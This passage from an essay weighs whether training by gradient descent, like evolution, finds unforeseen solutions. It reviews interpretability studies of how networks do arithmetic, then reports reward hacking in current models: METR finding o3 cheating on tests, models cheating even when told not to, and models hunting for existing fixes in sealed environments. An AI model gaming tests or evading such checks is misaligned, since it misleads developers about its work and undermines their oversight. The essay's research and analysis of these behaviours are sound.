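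There are also biases in the other direction. Researchers usually publish the final version of an experiment and leave out the scores that failed along the way. A loophole that nobody noticed can't appear in the collection. Feldt became suspicious because his solutions arrived too early and were too good. A solution that exploited a loophole but scored only slightly better than a legitimate one might have gone unnoticed.

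Results can also look more predictable in hindsight than they were, as Lehman and colleagues warn. Yudkowsky's remark about the beetles is a good example, since the result that seemed obvious to him was not quite the one Wade got.

The experimenters usually won in the end. They closed GenProg's loopholes, and even Ofria's organisms eventually stopped evolving new tricks, though the physicists gave up. People can change the score when they see that a result isn't what they wanted, which selection cannot do. But somebody has to check the result and be able to tell a cheat from a good solution. Babak Hodjat's system once solved a signal-routing problem with fewer rules than seemed possible, and the experimenters assumed that it had exploited a bug. They tested the solution on every possible case, and it was correct.

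## Whether the rule applies to gradient descent

AI companies today mostly use gradient descent, rather than evolution, to improve their neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable numbers called parameters. Orgel's rule is about evolution, so it applies here only if gradient descent shares the features that make evolution surprising.

### How gradient descent works

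Training requires examples with known answers and a formula for how wrong the network's answers are. The gradient of this error is a list with one entry for each parameter, which gives how fast the error rises as that parameter increases. Every step of training changes all the parameters at once:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the error

Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and predicts y = w × x. Its only example is x = 2, y = 6, and the error is the squared difference, (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the error is 16 and the gradient is −16. With a step size of 0.05, w rises to 1.8 and the error falls to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28, and later steps bring it ever closer to 3.

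Gradient descent has no more foresight than natural selection. It follows the local slope, which contains no information about a better solution on the far side of a hill. But it calculates a direction instead of trying variants, so it isn't a blind search. In a network with n parameters, a small random change typically alters the error by about 1/√n as much as an equally large change along the gradient, and half the time it makes the error worse. For a billion parameters, that ratio is about one in 32,000. Natural selection can need hundreds of generations to spread one good mutation, while gradient descent adjusts the billion parameters in a single step.

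People also choose the training data. A language model first learns to predict the next word in text written mostly by people, which ought to pull it towards human ways of doing things. Developers then often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and gradient descent makes higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This is closer to evolution, since the model tries variants.

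The outwitting reading, applied to gradient descent, would go like this:

1. Many different settings of the parameters score well in training.
2. Developers foresee few of the solutions that these settings produce.
3. Gradient descent does not favour a solution because developers foresaw it.
4. Therefore developers should expect trained networks to use solutions they did not foresee.

The third premise is doubtful for language models because they are trained on human text, and developers can foresee human methods more easily than others. Researchers have tested the argument on networks by examining their inner workings.

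### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. (On an ordinary clock, 9 + 7 = 4.) They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised these but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the others right too, although nobody had given it a method.

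It had learned to turn each number into an angle, represented by a sine and a cosine, and to combine the angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

- cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
- sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 7 is 210°. The cosine of their sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. The angle with that cosine and sine is 120°, which is 4 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and 120°. Answer 4 scores 1, answers 3 and 5 score 0.87, and answer 10 scores −1.

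With 113 hours, one such calculation isn't enough, because some wrong answer always scores 99.8% as well as the right one. The network did the calculation at five different speeds of rotation and added the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the next number up gets about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's calculation. The network did no better than chance without the five speeds, but slightly better than before without the other 95%. Those other speeds were useless leftovers, like the fin on Krcah's swimming creature, so a network can contain clutter as well as an ingenious method.

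There are other ways to do the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms, though its title suggests that they share a single abstract algorithm. The first premise therefore holds if we count mechanisms, but it is less secure if they are all versions of one algorithm.

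Researchers had more trouble with multiplication on such a clock. Networks learned it, but they seemed to use every speed of rotation at once, with no neat pattern. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this looked messy only because of how researchers examined it, so the hidden-function reading would have been good advice here. The network turns multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. On a clock with 7 hours, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, after which they repeat. In this list 6 is third and 5 is fifth, so their product is eighth. Because the list repeats after six places, the eighth number is the same as the second, which is 2, the remainder when 30 is divided by 7.

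### How language models do arithmetic

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit, and the two results combine to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, a method explained many times in the text it was trained on. It had apparently learned to explain addition from that text, but had to find its own way of doing it.

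Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found rotation again in three mid-sized models. The models represent a number by its size and its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and add by rotating around the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they suspect the models may also use other methods.

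Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. They found that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, with the same 28 neurons that it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant internal state from the sum 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. Researchers who already knew about the earlier unforeseen method had wrongly guessed that the model would rotate six places around the circle in which language models represent the months.

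The trigonometric account doesn't cover every model either. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) changed models' answers by replacing part of their internal state. The directions most like rotations produced 84% of the full effect in Llama3.1-8B but only 23% in the newer Gemma4-12B.

A periodic pattern isn't even good evidence that a network uses it. The pattern may look designed for arithmetic, but it can be a by-product of the numbers people write. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports patterns repeating every 2, 5 and 10 in very different language models, and also in a plain count of how often each number appears in text. An older type of network had a stronger pattern at 10 than a transformer trained on the same data, yet a simple classifier could not recover a number's last digit from it. Gould and Lewontin criticised a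 similar mistake in biology, which is to assume that a trait is an adaptation when it may be a by-product.

An unforeseen method may also be worse than the obvious one. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model seems to track the carry into each column as a continuous quantity and then round it down, which can cause an error that a pocket calculator never makes. A value of 1.51 safely becomes 1, but a little noise can push 1.98 up to 2, making the digit wrong by one.

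### Reward hacking in current models

An odd way of adding does no harm if the answers are right. Software is harder to score than addition. Developers usually train coding models to write programs that pass a set of tests, but a program can pass without doing its job, as GenProg's did by returning an empty list.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, caught OpenAI's o3 doing this in 2025. According to its report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluators first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores on a set of research tasks. They found cheating in three families of task, then read every run in those families and found far more, because checking only the high scores had missed many attempts to cheat that failed.

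Telling the model not to cheat did not stop it from cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, reproduces METR's results for different instructions. The model cheated in 80% of runs with the original wording, 80% when asked not to cheat, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

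Other tests give much lower rates of reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the grading function. Individual models took the shortcuts between 0% and 13.9% of the time. The rate depends heavily on the task and on what the evaluator counts as reward hacking.

One way to detect the problem is to keep some tests back. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) compared how programs did on the tests available during development with how they did on held-out tests that combine several features. One program passed 97% of the development tests and none of the held-out tests. But some failures occurred because the model had made each feature work by itself but not with the others, rather than because it had cheated.

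In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tried to prevent models from finding existing answers. He gave them 20 problems that the developers of three large software projects had since fixed, cut off internet access, and deleted the later versions containing the fixes. Nearly every model still looked for the answers, mostly on the hardest problems. Typically a model began honestly, got stuck, and then searched in more and more unlikely places. Gui chose problems hard enough to provoke this, so his results don't measure how often it happens in ordinary work. He calls the behavior a "learned shortcut" that models picked up in training environments where the answers were available.

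By 2026 nobody building these systems should be surprised that models reward hack. Gui knew about the obvious routes, so he blocked them beforehand. Listing all the routes is still hard, and it is unclear whether better models make it harder. Rogero reports that the coding company Cursor generally found more cheating in more capable models, while Zhao and colleagues found less.

### Is human evolution a bad guide to AI?

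Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks that people who worry about AI infer far too much from evolution. He argues against the "sharp left turn", a prediction that AI systems' abilities will suddenly leap ahead while the methods for keeping them under control stop working. Its supporters often point out that human abilities leapt ahead of anything natural selection had produced before.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that this happened because evolution works on two levels. Natural selection changes genes, genes build brains, and brains do most of the learning. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in the 20 years of a generation, and nearly all of that learning used to be lost when the person died. Culture let people pass some of it on. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture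 would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI training has no comparable body of lost learning to recover, because gradient descent directly changes the network that does the work.

Pope makes a similar point about aims. Humans evolved under selection for leaving descendants, yet many use contraception. Pope argues that a modern person's brain learns from modern experiences, which differ from those of people in the Stone Age. He therefore doesn't count contraception as a case of a system that behaved well in training and went wrong afterwards.

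Pope's argument is a strong one against predicting the speed of AI progress from human history. It doesn't affect the argument about unforeseen solutions, which needs no second level. Nanda's network and GenProg each had only one. It also doesn't show that trained systems will have the aims their developers want. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still use the comparison with human evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but their worry doesn't depend on it. If two different aims would lead to the same behaviour in training, the training score would be the same for both, however many levels the process has.

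A different objection is that AI developers, unlike evolution, aren't blind. Boudry and Friederich open *The Selfish Machine?* with Orgel's rule but argue that it is a poor guide to AI development. Developers understand something of what they build, make large deliberate changes and borrow ideas from one another. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domesticating animals, where breeders can favour docility. They are responding to the claim that competition will make AI systems selfish, and they accept that this would be a danger if AI systems ever reproduced without human supervision.

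Domestication is a good comparison, but it is less reassuring than they suggest. Muir's violent hens were domestic animals whose parents had been chosen by a professional breeder. Once he saw the result, he could select differently, and developers can also change the data, fix the score and train again. They can look inside the network too, though this is slow. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human work to understand what its tools showed for a prompt of a few dozen words. The tools captured only part of the calculation.

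### Unforeseen solutions and unintended aims

The claim that training will find solutions we did not foresee is much easier to defend than the claim that trained systems will have aims we did not intend. Nanda's network found an unforeseen solution but had no aims. Rogero mentions a network that learned to spot pneumonia on X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken them, since some hospitals had more cases. It did badly on unfamiliar scans, but it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

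The second claim follows from the first only if at least two more premises hold. The system must have something worth calling an aim, meaning that it pursues the same result by different means as circumstances change. And training must have produced an aim that the developers didn't want, even though a better one would have scored just as well.

Reward hacking is some evidence for both. A model that tries one route to the answer after another looks more like something with an aim than an X-ray classifier does, although Gui's phrase "learned shortcut" suggests a habit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about which code style the grader preferred, even in details such as single or double quotation marks, and measured how much the copies' code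 differed. The difference was larger in models that had previously learned to reward hack. These models seem to aim for whatever the grader prefers, which is an unintended aim but a narrow one, and very different from seeking power or survival.

### When the variations are not blind

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, combines a language model with selection. People supply a program and a way to score it. The language model proposes changes, a computer scores the new versions, and the best become the starting point for further proposals. The model has learned from a great deal of human code and mathematics, so its proposals are not blind.

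AlphaEvolve suggests that a search need not be blind to find something experts wouldn't have tried. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying a famous method from 1969 twice takes 49. Mathematicians soon had a version that also uses 48 but avoids complex numbers. There was little room for cheating, because anyone can check that a method is correct and count its multiplications.

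When the score is weaker, knowledge can make things worse. GenProg found the empty list by making edits without any understanding of the tests. Gui's models knew that somebody had probably already fixed the problem, and they knew where programmers usually keep such fixes.
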